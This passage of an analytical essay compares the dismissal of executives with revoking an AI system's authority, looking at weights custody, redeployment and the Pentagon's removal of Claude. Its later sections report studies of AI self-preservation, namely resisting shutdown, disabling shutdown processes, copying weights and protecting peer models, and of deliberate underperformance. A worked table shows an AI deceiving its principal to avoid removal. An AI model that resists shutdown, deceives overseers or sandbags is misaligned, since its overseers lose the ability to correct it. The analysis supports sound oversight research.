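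Zoph said Thinking Machines fired him "only after it learned I would be leaving the company". He called any suggestion that the company had told him it was firing him for performance or unethical conduct "false and defamatory", according to The Independent's *Co-founder of $12 billion AI startup fired after relationship with junior colleague*, which drew on Wall Street Journal reporting. The Journal's sources said Murati had also learned of a relationship between him and a colleague who did not report to him. They said he and two others had asked for him to have more say in decisions, and Murati replied by asking why he had not been doing his job. She fired him two days later.

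Fidji Simo, a senior executive at OpenAI, gave her staff a timeline closer to Zoph's. She wrote that Zoph had told Murati on Monday that he was considering leaving, and that Murati fired him on Wednesday. She added that OpenAI did not share Murati's concerns about him (Kahn and Goldman, 2026, *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup*). Simo was not neutral, since she was hiring him. Both accounts could also be partly true, because a company may be unhappy with an executive who is already planning to leave.

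Murati announced Zoph's departure and named Soumith Chintala as the new chief technology officer in the same post, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Hires Three Staffers From Mira Murati’s AI Startup* (2026). About an hour later, Simo announced that OpenAI had hired Zoph and two other researchers, Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz, The Information reported. She said the hiring had been "in the works for several weeks".

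Schoenholz and Metz, another co-founder, resigned in messages to colleagues during Murati's staff meeting, reportedly surprising her. Two more people left the next day. Of the five who left that week, four went to OpenAI.

Loyalty to Zoph may have had little to do with these departures. A former OpenAI researcher in touch with the start-up's staff told Kahn and Goldman that people left mostly for money and that OpenAI was offering "insane packages". Established companies could also offer more computing power, and shares that staff could expect to sell sooner. The same researcher suggested that Simo had seen a chance to damage the start-up's fundraising by hiring away well-known people. That would be predatory hiring, but the researcher was an outsider guessing at her motives.

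Reports on the dispute mention no lawsuit. Thinking Machines would have had difficulty winning one in California, as xAI did in its case against OpenAI the same year.

Zoph left OpenAI on 19 June, five months after he arrived, and neither side gave a public reason, according to WinBuzzer's *Barret Zoph Leaves OpenAI Again After Five-Month Return* (2026). Bueno Rebolledo and Bhat's *Thinking Machines Lab co-founder Barret Zoph joins Google* (2026) reported that he announced in August that he was joining Google DeepMind as a vice president of research. He had worked for three competing AI companies within eight months.

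Thinking Machines kept losing people but continued to develop its products. By August, roughly a third of its founding team had left, according to The Next Web's *Barret Zoph is going back to Google*. Some left before Zoph, including Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder who joined Meta in 2025. In July, the company released its first model trained from scratch and published its weights, according to Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026).

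In September, the company was in talks to raise money at a valuation of at least $40 billion, according to The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions*. It hoped to raise $5 billion to $6 billion, about half of it from the chip maker Nvidia, according to Dina's (2026) *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise*. In November, it was still preparing to raise the money, according to Стаценко's Russian news report *Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь $5 млрд*.

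A valuation of $40 billion would be more than three times the company's valuation in 2025, though less than it had sought just before Zoph left. Investors evidently did not think his departure had ruined the company, but they may have offered less than they would have if all its founders had stayed.

### Why these dismissals held

The threat to leave was real in all three cases, but no rich partner had promised everyone a job.

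| Company | Who was ready to take over | Who left or threatened to leave | Where they could go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saatchi & Saatchi | An acting chairman, who soon resigned | At least seven senior executives left | A new agency with no international offices |
| TCW | A bond manager that TCW had just bought | More than half of the bond professionals left | A new fund manager |
| Thinking Machines | A new chief technology officer | Five people left in the first week | Mostly OpenAI, which had chosen whom to hire |
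| OpenAI, 2023 | Two interim chief executives in three days | 747 of 770 employees threatened to leave | Microsoft, which had offered jobs to all of them |

Having a successor ready helped these dismissals hold, but Saatchi & Saatchi's held even though its acting chairman left to join the man he had replaced. Its shareholders had watched their investment shrink for years, and the directors needed their support, so both had strong reasons not to reverse the decision. Société Générale owned TCW. At Thinking Machines, the chief executive who fired Zoph stayed in charge and could speak to staff herself. OpenAI's directors had no shareholders behind them and were soon divided.

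It also matters what would have happened without a dismissal. The inequality G > p × C assumes that the staff will stay if the board keeps the leader, but Zoph had reportedly said that he might leave, and TCW believed that Gundlach was about to go. Let r be the chance of an exodus if the board does nothing. Dismissal then makes sense if

G > (p − r) × C

Suppose that G is 10, C is 40 and the chance of an exodus after a dismissal is 60 per cent. If the staff would otherwise certainly stay, the expected loss from the dismissal is 24, which is more than G, so the board should keep the leader. If there is a 45 per cent chance that they will leave anyway, the dismissal adds only 15 percentage points. The extra expected loss is then 6, which is less than G, so the board should go ahead.

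A leader who secretly prepares to leave can therefore make dismissal more attractive if the board finds out. The preparations make the threat more credible, but they also give the board less to gain by backing down. A board that already dislikes its leader may be too quick to believe that the leader is disloyal, and some of the TCW jurors suspected that this had happened at TCW.

### The dismissals nobody hears about

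These cases are not a representative sample, because newspapers covered them only when the people were famous, the sums were large or the two sides attacked each other in public. The Los Angeles Times noted during the TCW case that most such disputes end in a quiet settlement. Dismissals get even less attention when nobody leaves with the executive.

Boards that give in before they dismiss anyone are even harder to find. Suppose 100 boards want to remove a leader whom staff might follow. Forty decide it is too risky and tell nobody. The other 60 go ahead, and 55 of them lose almost no one, while five lose a whole team and end up in the newspapers. Someone who read about only those five would think dismissals usually lead to mass departures, and would not know that the threat had stopped 40 boards from acting.

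Maurice Saatchi nearly lost his job in March 1994, nine months before the board dismissed him, and kept it only because Scott intervened. The public learned of this in January 1995, when Russell answered Saatchi's publicity campaign, and might never have learned of it if Saatchi had left quietly.

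## How an AI system dismissed by one principal can be put to work by another

A dismissed chief executive has to find a new employer, but an AI model that one customer dismisses may already be working for thousands of others. Many organisations can run copies of the same model at once, and if one stops, the rest can carry on. *Redeployment* means putting a dismissed delegate to work for another principal. Redeploying an AI system depends mainly on who holds the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

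### What dismissing an AI system involves

Suppose a furniture retailer buys its timber through an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with software tools. The agent combines a model with written instructions, stored notes about suppliers, and accounts on the retailer's purchasing and payment systems. The retailer can dismiss the agent without changing the model. It cancels the agent's accounts and access to sales data, reassigns its open orders, and tells suppliers to accept no more orders from it. If staff overlook one password, the agent may go on buying timber.

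The US government dismissed an AI system in this way in 2026. Its defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024. The defence department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, then designated the company a supply chain risk, which excluded it from supplying national security systems.

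The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes how agencies complied. The government's personnel office blocked access to Claude immediately, and the Department of Homeland Security ordered firewall blocks. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused a request to authorise a Claude model. On 5 March, the defence department's chief information officer told its units to remove Anthropic's products from all their systems within 180 days.

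Replacing Claude took months, although blocking access took only days. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) said Anthropic had offered to keep supplying it at nominal cost, with help from the company's engineers. The department therefore kept using a system it had called a security risk. Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, said about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved to other companies' models by September (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The department had stopped using Anthropic's products by early October. This was later than planned because Claude was part of several systems, according to a BBC report relayed by 정 (2026) in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*.

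Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts. In August, Judge Rita Lin struck down the designation made under one law as unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. In September, a federal appeals court upheld a parallel designation under another law by two votes to one, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reported. Neither case put the department's right to stop using Claude in doubt, and MeriTalk noted that even Lin's ruling left it free to choose another supplier by lawful means.

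### Who can put the model to work again

| Arrangement | Who holds the weights | Who can redeploy the model |
|---|---|---|
| The customer rents the model from a developer | The developer, or a cloud company on its behalf | The developer, which may already serve many other customers |
| The customer runs the model on its own machines under a licence | The developer and the customer | The developer, and the customer as far as the licence allows |
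| The developer has published the weights | Anyone who has downloaded them | Anyone with enough computing power |
| The principal has the only copy | The principal | Only the principal, unless somebody copies or steals the weights |

A customer that rents a model can end only its own use of it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in March that the Department of War's designation of the company as a supply chain risk left the vast majority of its customers unaffected. Government lawyers later told the court that defence contractors could still use Claude for work outside the department, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

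Even parts of the same government went on working with Anthropic. Lin's order cites news reports from April that the National Security Agency, part of the defence department, and NASA had begun deploying Mythos, a newer Anthropic model. Lin had suspended the government's measures by then, and Mythos was not the model the department was removing. But a large organisation may find it hard to keep a dismissed supplier's systems out of every office.

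A developer can withdraw a rented model from all customers without deleting its weights. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, then restored it for paying users within days because many of them complained. In November 2025, Anthropic promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* to keep the weights of every model it had publicly released for at least as long as the company exists, partly so that it could offer old models again. A customer who dismisses a model for bad behavior therefore cannot assume that the model will disappear when the developer retires it.

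When a customer runs a licensed model on its own machines, the developer and the customer can each operate without the other. The defence department's use of Claude came close to this arrangement. Anthropic supplied the model to the department or its contractors, and could not then "access, alter, or shut down" it or see what users typed. Anthropic could therefore enforce its limits on the department's use of Claude only through its contracts. If Anthropic had ended the relationship itself, the copies already in place could have kept running until the department or a contractor removed them.

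A principal has the least control over an AI system whose weights are published. *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that Claude's replacements at the Pentagon include Nvidia's Nemotron, a family of models with published weights. If the Pentagon later dropped Nemotron, any other government could still run an identical copy, and Nvidia could not recall it. A licence can forbid certain uses, but enforcing it requires finding out who is breaking it.

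A principal that holds the only copy of a model can decide whether anyone uses it again. Suppose a bank trains its own model to detect fraud and shares it with nobody. The bank's board can order the engineers to delete the model, lock it away, sell it or move it to another department, but it depends on them to carry out the order and find every backup. If the bank fails, the people winding it up may sell the weights to pay its creditors, whatever the board intended.

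### What moves and what stays

Whoever holds a model's weights can sell, copy or delete them. A new principal that wants the model needs an agreement with the holder, or just a download if the weights are public. Nobody can sell a human leader's skill, and the leader can refuse a new job and can only do one at a time.

| Part of the system | Where it ends up after a dismissal | What a human leader does with the equivalent |
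|---|---|---|
| General ability | With everyone who holds the weights | Takes it along |
| Special training | With whoever holds the specially trained version | Takes most of it along |
| Memory of past work | With whoever stores the files | Remembers much of it |
| Confidential data | With the old principal, unless the developer kept a copy or trained on it | Remembers some of it, but may not use trade secrets |
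| Connected tools | With the old principal | Leaves them behind |
| Human operators | Wherever they choose to work | May persuade them to follow |

The greatest difference between a dismissed leader and a dismissed model is memory. A leader who moves to a competitor still knows the old company's prices, so the company has to rely on promises and the courts to protect them. A model normally does not learn from its conversations, and it can use earlier work only if somebody has stored a record and supplies it again. The copies of Claude that the defence department used did not change after installation, and Anthropic could not see the department's prompts, so what Claude read for the department did not pass to Anthropic's other customers through the model.

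Training a model on a company's records can expose some of that information to whoever uses the model next. If the furniture retailer trains its model on 5,000 past purchases, the model may learn which suppliers accept lower prices, and it may later reproduce parts of the records. A competitor that obtained this version would get some of the retailer's knowledge along with the model's general ability. If the retailer instead kept the records in a separate database for the agent to consult, it could dismiss the agent and keep the database.

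The tools and surrounding software also affect how well a system works. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home produced as much work as four hours on government systems. The official attributed the difference to features the government's AI platform lacked, such as a way to build agents or connect to an email inbox. This is only one person's impression, but it fits the experience of Wall Street's star analysts, who did worse when they moved to banks with weaker resources. A model keeps its general ability when it moves, but a new principal may get much less from it until engineers have connected it to data and tools.

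The old principal has the opposite problem of fitting a new model into its existing tools. Claude had been part of Maven Smart System, military software made by Palantir. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said in October that other models had replaced Claude without affecting operations. Michael said Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better and found xAI's Grok far faster. Both men had reason to be positive, since Palantir sells the ability to switch models and Michael was defending the department's decision. Still, Maven had switched months before September, while some other systems took until about October.

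The people who run an AI system can also move to a competitor. Suppose two engineers spent a year writing the timber agent's instructions, testing its decisions and learning when to overrule it. If a competitor rents the same model and hires both engineers, they may be able to rebuild the agent in weeks without taking any of the retailer's files. Without them, the competitor would have to repeat much of the testing. The retailer may therefore lose more from the engineers' departure than from a competitor's use of the same model.

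### Distillation as a partial substitute

A company that cannot get a model's weights may still be able to copy some of the model's abilities through *distillation*. Engineers collect the model's answers to many questions and train a new model to give similar ones.

In January 2025, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek used its R1 model to prepare about 800,000 examples and trained several smaller models on them. One of these gained much of R1's ability, but not all of it. It scored 72.6 per cent on a difficult American mathematics competition, compared with 79.8 per cent for R1, and 62.1 per cent on graduate-level science questions, compared with 71.5 per cent. When DeepSeek trained the same small model by trial and error instead, it scored only 47 per cent on the mathematics competition.

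Both the company that loses an AI agent and its competitors can use distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. A retailer that expects to lose its timber agent could save the agent's decisions and train a replacement on them to keep part of the agent's skill. A competitor could rent the original model and train a cheaper one on its answers.

AI developers commonly forbid customers to build competing models by distillation, and can close the accounts of those who try. But customers who spread their questions over many accounts can be hard to distinguish from ordinary users. Once engineers lose access to the original model, they also cannot get its answers on new kinds of tasks, so the replacement may do badly on anything the saved answers do not cover.

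### Restraints and where they fail

An exclusive licence can keep a developer from offering a model to anyone else, but only while the parties keep to it. An October 2025 agreement loosened OpenAI's exclusive commitment to Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, for some products. In February 2026, Amazon said it would invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, on conditions that included exclusive hosting of some of OpenAI's technology. Microsoft publicly disputed that Amazon would have that exclusivity, and in March it was reportedly considering legal action, according to Index.vn's *OpenAI ends Microsoft legal peril over its $50 billion Amazon deal*.

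OpenAI and Microsoft announced new terms on 27 April, as Foley (2026) reported in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*. OpenAI may now offer all its products on any cloud. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products runs until 2032 but is no longer exclusive. Amazon quickly moved to offer OpenAI's models on its own cloud, GeekWire reported.

Microsoft did not dismiss OpenAI's models, and OpenAI's products still normally appear on Azure first. But if Microsoft dropped the models now, OpenAI could keep serving customers through Amazon. Microsoft's licence covers the models until 2032, even if the two companies fall out. A retailer with an exclusive licence to one model cannot stop a competitor from renting another developer's model that buys timber just as well.

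Confidentiality and deletion terms protect data and weights after a contract ends. A customer can require a developer to delete the customer's prompts and never train on them, and a developer can require a customer to delete licensed weights. Neither can easily check that the other has complied. R1's published weights, for example, take up about 700 gigabytes and fit on a portable drive. If a developer has already trained on a customer's data, deleting the original files does not remove what the model learned. The surest remedy is to retrain the model without the data, which can be very expensive.

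Custody of the weights is a stronger restraint because it does not depend on a promise from someone who already has a copy. A company can keep the weights on closely guarded machines and require two people to approve any transfer. These protections can fail through theft, carelessness or an insider's actions. In February 2023, Meta began sharing the weights of its LLaMA model with approved researchers, and about a week later somebody posted them publicly online. An AI system might also copy itself to other computers without permission. Custody does not restrain whoever holds the weights, so a customer who rents a model still depends on the developer's decisions.

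Governments can restrict where a model is deployed. In October 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft would cover deploying restricted models overseas, but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. A Chinese developer might therefore need permission to install a restricted model in a foreign customer's data centre, but could let the same customer use it over the internet from servers in China. The draft also exempts technology already public through open-source releases. Because these are export controls, they would not stop one Chinese company from redeploying a model that another had dismissed.

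Export rules can also change before they have much effect. In January 2025, the US government issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of the most powerful unpublished models. In May, two days before companies had to comply with most of the rule, a new administration announced that it would rescind it.

A powerful principal may also try to stop others from using a system it has dismissed. In February, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The ban resembled a non-compete agreement, although Anthropic had never signed one. Lin found that the supply chain law did not give Hegseth the power to impose the ban, and blocked it.

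The threat had already frightened some customers. One partner, which had been paying Anthropic millions of dollars a year, switched to a competing model for its work with the US Food and Drug Administration. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the government's measures, according to Lin's order. Anthropic feared losing at least half of its revenue from defence contractors and similar customers if all the measures stood. The narrower exclusion that the appeals court upheld keeps Claude out of military contracts but lets Anthropic sell it to everyone else.

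## Whether redeployment would weaken the power to revoke an AI's authority

The US defence department could stop using Claude because other companies' models could do the same work. A company or government without a good replacement may hesitate to withdraw an AI system's authority, especially if a rival has the same system or could soon get it.

The inequality for a board, G > (p − r) × C, also applies when a principal decides whether to revoke an AI system's authority. G is now the harm the principal avoids by revoking it, minus the value of the work the principal loses. C is the harm to the principal if a rival uses the system, and p − r is how much revocation raises the chance that a rival will.

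### What a rival's copy changes

Suppose a delivery company uses an AI system to plan routes and hire drivers. The system saves 12 a year more than the best replacement would, but it sometimes signs contracts without permission, which causes expected harm of 20. The gain from replacing it, G, is therefore 8. If a competitor had the system and the company did not, the competitor could undercut the company and take customers worth 15 a year.

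If the competitor already has a copy, revoking would leave the company 7 worse off, because the company would give up its own advantage while the competitor kept using its copy. The competitor has the system either way, so p − r is zero, and the lost customers instead reduce G from 8 to −7. The result would be the same if the competitor had a different system that worked equally well, so the pressure comes from competition, not redeployment.

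If the company holds the only copy of the weights, it can lock them away, and the competitor cannot undercut it unless somebody steals them, perhaps with help from an engineer who used to run the system. If revoking raises the chance of theft by 4 percentage points, the expected loss is 0.6, and the company is 7.4 better off by revoking.

Redeployment matters more when a developer holds the weights and has promised to supply only this company, because the developer can sell the system to the competitor once the company ends the contract. If the chance of a sale is 70 per cent, the expected loss of 10.5 exceeds the gain of 8, so the company keeps a system it would otherwise have replaced. It could instead replace the system and pay the developer to leave it idle, much as a British employer pays an executive on garden leave. Any fee below 8 a year would be worthwhile.

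These arguments are about incentives, and their numbers are invented. The removal of Claude is a single real case, and it only partly supports them. The department removed Claude even though others could still use it, but moving the work took months.

### How an AI system differs from a dismissed leader

| Question | Dismissed leader | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides on the move? | The leader and the new employer | Whoever holds the weights, with or without the system's agreement |
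| How many principals can it serve? | Usually one at a time | As many as have a copy and the computing power to run it |
| Who might take its side? | Colleagues and clients | People who depend on it, and perhaps other AI agents |
| Who bargains? | The leader | Usually the developer or the rival |

People who depend on a system can make it hard to withdraw, even if they have no formal say, as OpenAI found with GPT-4o.

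There is also some evidence that AI agents protect one another. Potter, Crispino and colleagues (2026) found in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* that all the models they tested sometimes acted to protect another model. Some disabled shutdown processes, and some copied the other model's weights elsewhere. *Peer-Preservation in LLMs*, a replication with five of the models, found more resistance when the two agents had worked well together. The models protected a human employee who might be fired about as much as an AI agent that might be shut down.

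These agents behaved somewhat like loyal staff, but they cannot resign and follow a colleague to a rival because their principal controls their accounts and the computers they run on. A principal that relies on many agents therefore has more reason to fear sabotage than a mass departure.

### A developer with other customers

A developer that sells to many customers has a good outside option when one of them leaves. Suppose it earns 10 a year from each of ten customers, and one leaves because of a fault that would cost 15 to fix. Over the next year, the developer loses 10 by letting that customer go, which is less than the cost of the fix. If one of the customer's rivals takes its place and pays 8, the developer loses only 2. But if two customers leave and nobody replaces them, the developer loses 20 and should fix the fault.

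*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) reaches a related conclusion about whole populations of AI systems. In its model, systems that keep more resources displace those that keep fewer. AI then stays aligned with people, meaning that it still cares about their interests, only if misaligned systems reliably suffer some loss. Customers can impose that loss by leaving, and developers by retiring a system. A rival who takes up a revoked system therefore reduces the loss and helps the system survive. The model is simplified, and nobody has measured how much customers' departures affect the way developers train their systems.

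### An AI system that resists removal

Competitors and developers can put pressure on a principal even if the AI system has no aims of its own. A system that acts as if it had aims could add to that pressure by resisting removal.

*SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models in 142 simulated workplace scenarios. A simulated person gave each AI agent a decision about itself, such as whether to shut down or report its own mistake. In 26.4 per cent of episodes, the agent tried to prevent, delay or reverse the outcome its principal needed. Rates by model ranged from 4 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 64 per cent for its older Gemini 3.1 Pro. The overall rate was highest, at 69 per cent, when agents had to give up access or computing power, which revoking an AI's authority usually involves.

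Zhang and colleagues found that AI agents resisted less when they had less to lose. In one set of scenarios, agents resisted and blocked the outcome in 24 per cent of episodes when they faced permanent deletion, but in only 12 per cent when they faced a restricted mode that kept their settings and data. The effect varied widely between models, and Gemini 3.1 Pro hardly changed. The study did not test a transfer to another principal, so it supports only the general idea that a milder outcome can reduce resistance.

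Sometimes the agents seemed to be protecting their work or other people. A coding agent resisted uninstalling itself and deleting its memory in 10 per cent of episodes. The figure rose to 54 per cent when the memory also held the only copy of a free clinic's notes, which an offer of work elsewhere would not have saved.

The scenarios were artificial. The simulated person stopped replying after handing over the decision. Zhang and colleagues could read the reasoning of three models, and in two of them it described almost every episode as a test. However, telling agents they were in a test made little difference.

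A principal can make removal easier by not relying on the agent to carry it out. When agents resisted, they blocked the outcome in 82 per cent of cases if they had to take the final step themselves, but in fewer than half if the step would happen unless they interfered.

### Why further use could reduce resistance or encourage misbehaviour

In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) call an AI system *corrigible* if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it or turn it off. They studied a system that pursues one goal until somebody presses a shutdown button, and then gets a fixed reward for shutting down. They proved that the system has reason to prevent people from pressing the button if the reward is too low, and to make them press it if the reward is too high.

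The same reasoning applies if the system's reward for accepting removal is further use by another principal. Suppose a system would achieve 10, by its own measure, if it kept its present job, and has a 50 per cent chance of losing that job if it behaves normally. Deceiving its principal would use up 1 of the 10 but cut the chance of removal to 10 per cent. Misbehaving on purpose would also use up 1 but raise the chance of removal to 90 per cent.

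| Value of further use elsewhere | Behave normally | Deceive to stay | Misbehave to leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **5** | **8.1** | 0.9 |
| 8 | **9** | 8.9 | 8.1 |
| 12 | 11 | 9.3 | **11.7** |

If the system gets nothing after dismissal, it does best by deceiving its principal. If further use is worth 8, it does best by behaving normally. If a rival offers something worth 12, it does best by getting itself dismissed. Soares and colleagues considered setting the reward so that the system does equally well whether or not it shuts down, but none of the proposals they studied met all their requirements. Setting the reward would be harder still for a principal if a rival decided what to offer the system.

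*Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) defends building systems that want to shut down. Such a system might manipulate people into turning it off, but if it had access to its own off-button, it could press that instead. This answer does not carry over to redeployment, because a system that gets itself dismissed to join a rival may go on causing harm there.

A system designed to serve its principal might have no reason to accept a rival's offer. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) modelled a robot that aims to do what is good for a human but is unsure what that is. Suppose it thinks an action has a 60 per cent chance of being worth 10 to the human and a 40 per cent chance of being worth minus 10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average. If the robot asks first, a human who knows what is best will allow the good action and switch the robot off before the bad one, so asking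 is worth 6 on average. The robot therefore has a reason to keep its off-switch working.

The robot loses this reason to let a human switch it off if it is certain what the human wants and thinks the human might make a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left the case of a second human to future work. If a robot served two competing companies, one might switch it off because its work was helping the other, so the robot could not treat being switched off as evidence that its work was bad for both.

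Whether a system gains anything from redeployment may also depend on what it counts as itself. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) describes models trained to identify with different things, such as their weights, their goal or a single running copy. When the models had a say in building a successor, those whose self-concept could include the successor made it a continuation of themselves about half the time, against the operator's instructions. Models without this training did so 4 per cent of the time. It seems nobody has tested this, but a model that identified with its weights might likewise treat a copy run by a rival as itself, while one that identified with a single running copy might not.

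### What an AI system could bargain with

An AI system that expects a rival to use it could demand better treatment for staying or for leaving quietly. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein 2026) suggests that an AI with its own goals might try to move itself to its owner's competitor in exchange for resources or some freedom. Salib and Goldstein think present law makes conflict likely because an owner may change or delete an AI at will. In their model, humans and an AI each get a payoff of 3,000 if they leave each other alone and 1,000 if both attack. If only one side attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Each side therefore does better by attacking, whatever the other does.

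Salib and Goldstein propose letting AIs own property, make enforceable contracts and sue people who harm them. If each trade is worth 3 to each side, after 1,667 trades each has more than the 5,000 it could get by attacking. The proposal would also give an AI a lawful outside option, because it could trade with anyone willing. An AI that could find another customer would have less reason to fight a principal who ended its contract, but it could demand better terms before the contract ended. Salib and Goldstein treat all humans as one player, so they do not analyze what happens when two principals compete for the same AI.

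More modestly, Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* proposes paying a misaligned system to admit its aims, report security flaws or end its sabotage. A foundation would hold the money and spend it on the system's behalf. Redwood Research expects early systems to accept fairly small payments because they have poor alternatives. They are too weak to take control, and more capable models with different aims will soon replace them.

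A rival's standing offer could raise the least an AI would accept in a deal. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* notes that this minimum depends on the AI's best outside option, and that people may not offer a deal if they expect others to outbid them. It also suggests a sanctuary for AIs that have escaped from their developers and would accept an allowance instead of trying to take control. This sanctuary would be a standing offer to AIs, although its purpose would be to make them less dangerous.

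An AI system has more reason than a human leader to doubt a rival's promise. A leader can quit if the rival breaks its word, but a rival that already has a system's weights can run them without keeping any promise, and the system cannot sue. In the example based on Soares and colleagues' model, further use worth 8 was enough to prevent deception. If the system thought the rival had only a 25 per cent chance of keeping its word, the offer would be worth 2, which is too little to prevent deception.

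### When the comparison with a dismissed leader holds

The comparison between an AI system and a dismissed leader fails when one principal holds the only copy of the system's weights. Hart and Moore's entrepreneur can bargain by threatening to quit, but this principal does not need the system's agreement, and the system has no outside option unless the weights leak.

An AI system may still do poor work on purpose. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests, agents deliberately gave wrong answers in 24 per cent of episodes when a high score would lead to their replacement and deletion, compared with 5 per cent when the score had no such consequence. Deliberate errors could make a system harder to assess, but they don't give it an outside option, and a principal that notices them has another reason to remove it.

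The comparison is much closer when several principals have similar systems. Each has the right to revoke its own system's authority, but whoever does so first falls behind the others. Like a board that fears losing its staff, a principal may then keep a system it no longer trusts. This can happen even if the system has no aims and is never redeployed. But the principal fears its competitors more than the system itself, so a good replacement would remove most of the pressure to keep it.

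### Agreements not to take up a revoked system

Principals could agree that when one of them revokes a system's authority for safety reasons, the others will stop using it or refuse to adopt it. Suppose both delivery companies use the faulty system. The table shows how each would fare compared with continuing as they are.

| | Competitor stops | Competitor continues |
|---|---|---|
| Company stops | Both gain 8 | Company loses 7, competitor gains 15 |
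| Company continues | Company gains 15, competitor loses 7 | No change |

Both companies would do better if both stopped than if both continued. But each does 7 better by continuing, whatever the other does, so a promise alone to stop is not credible. A penalty of more than 7 for breaking the agreement would make stopping the better choice. If a company that cheats has only a 50 per cent chance of getting caught, the penalty must be more than 14.

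The companies may also keep the agreement because they expect it to last. A company that cheats might gain 15 in the first year and nothing afterwards, once the other starts using the system again. If both keep the agreement, each gains 16 over two years. This reasoning fails if a one-year lead would drive the other company out of business.

An agreement is harder to reach when the system harms outsiders. In the example, each company bears the harm of 20 itself, so it has something to gain from stopping. If the harm fell on the public instead, each company would lose the 12 that the system saves if both stopped, and neither would want to agree. A regulator could change that by making the companies pay for the harm.

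The principals would also need to decide whose safety claims to believe. A company might call a system unsafe so that its competitors had to stop using it, and a government might do so to punish the developer, as one of the two courts in the Anthropic dispute found. An independent test would help, but a rival might reasonably reply that the fault came from how the first principal had set up the system. Competition authorities could also object if competitors jointly refused, without good evidence of danger, to buy from a supplier.

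No agreement of this kind seems to be in force. Salib and Goldstein discuss a more ambitious proposal for a global "kill switch", a set of linked procedures for shutting down every copy of a dangerous AI. They acknowledge that it may be infeasible, but argue that even an unreliable switch could make an AI less willing to attack people. An agreement among principals could also be useful without including everyone. In the example of the developer with ten customers, it was enough for two to leave, provided nobody replaced them.
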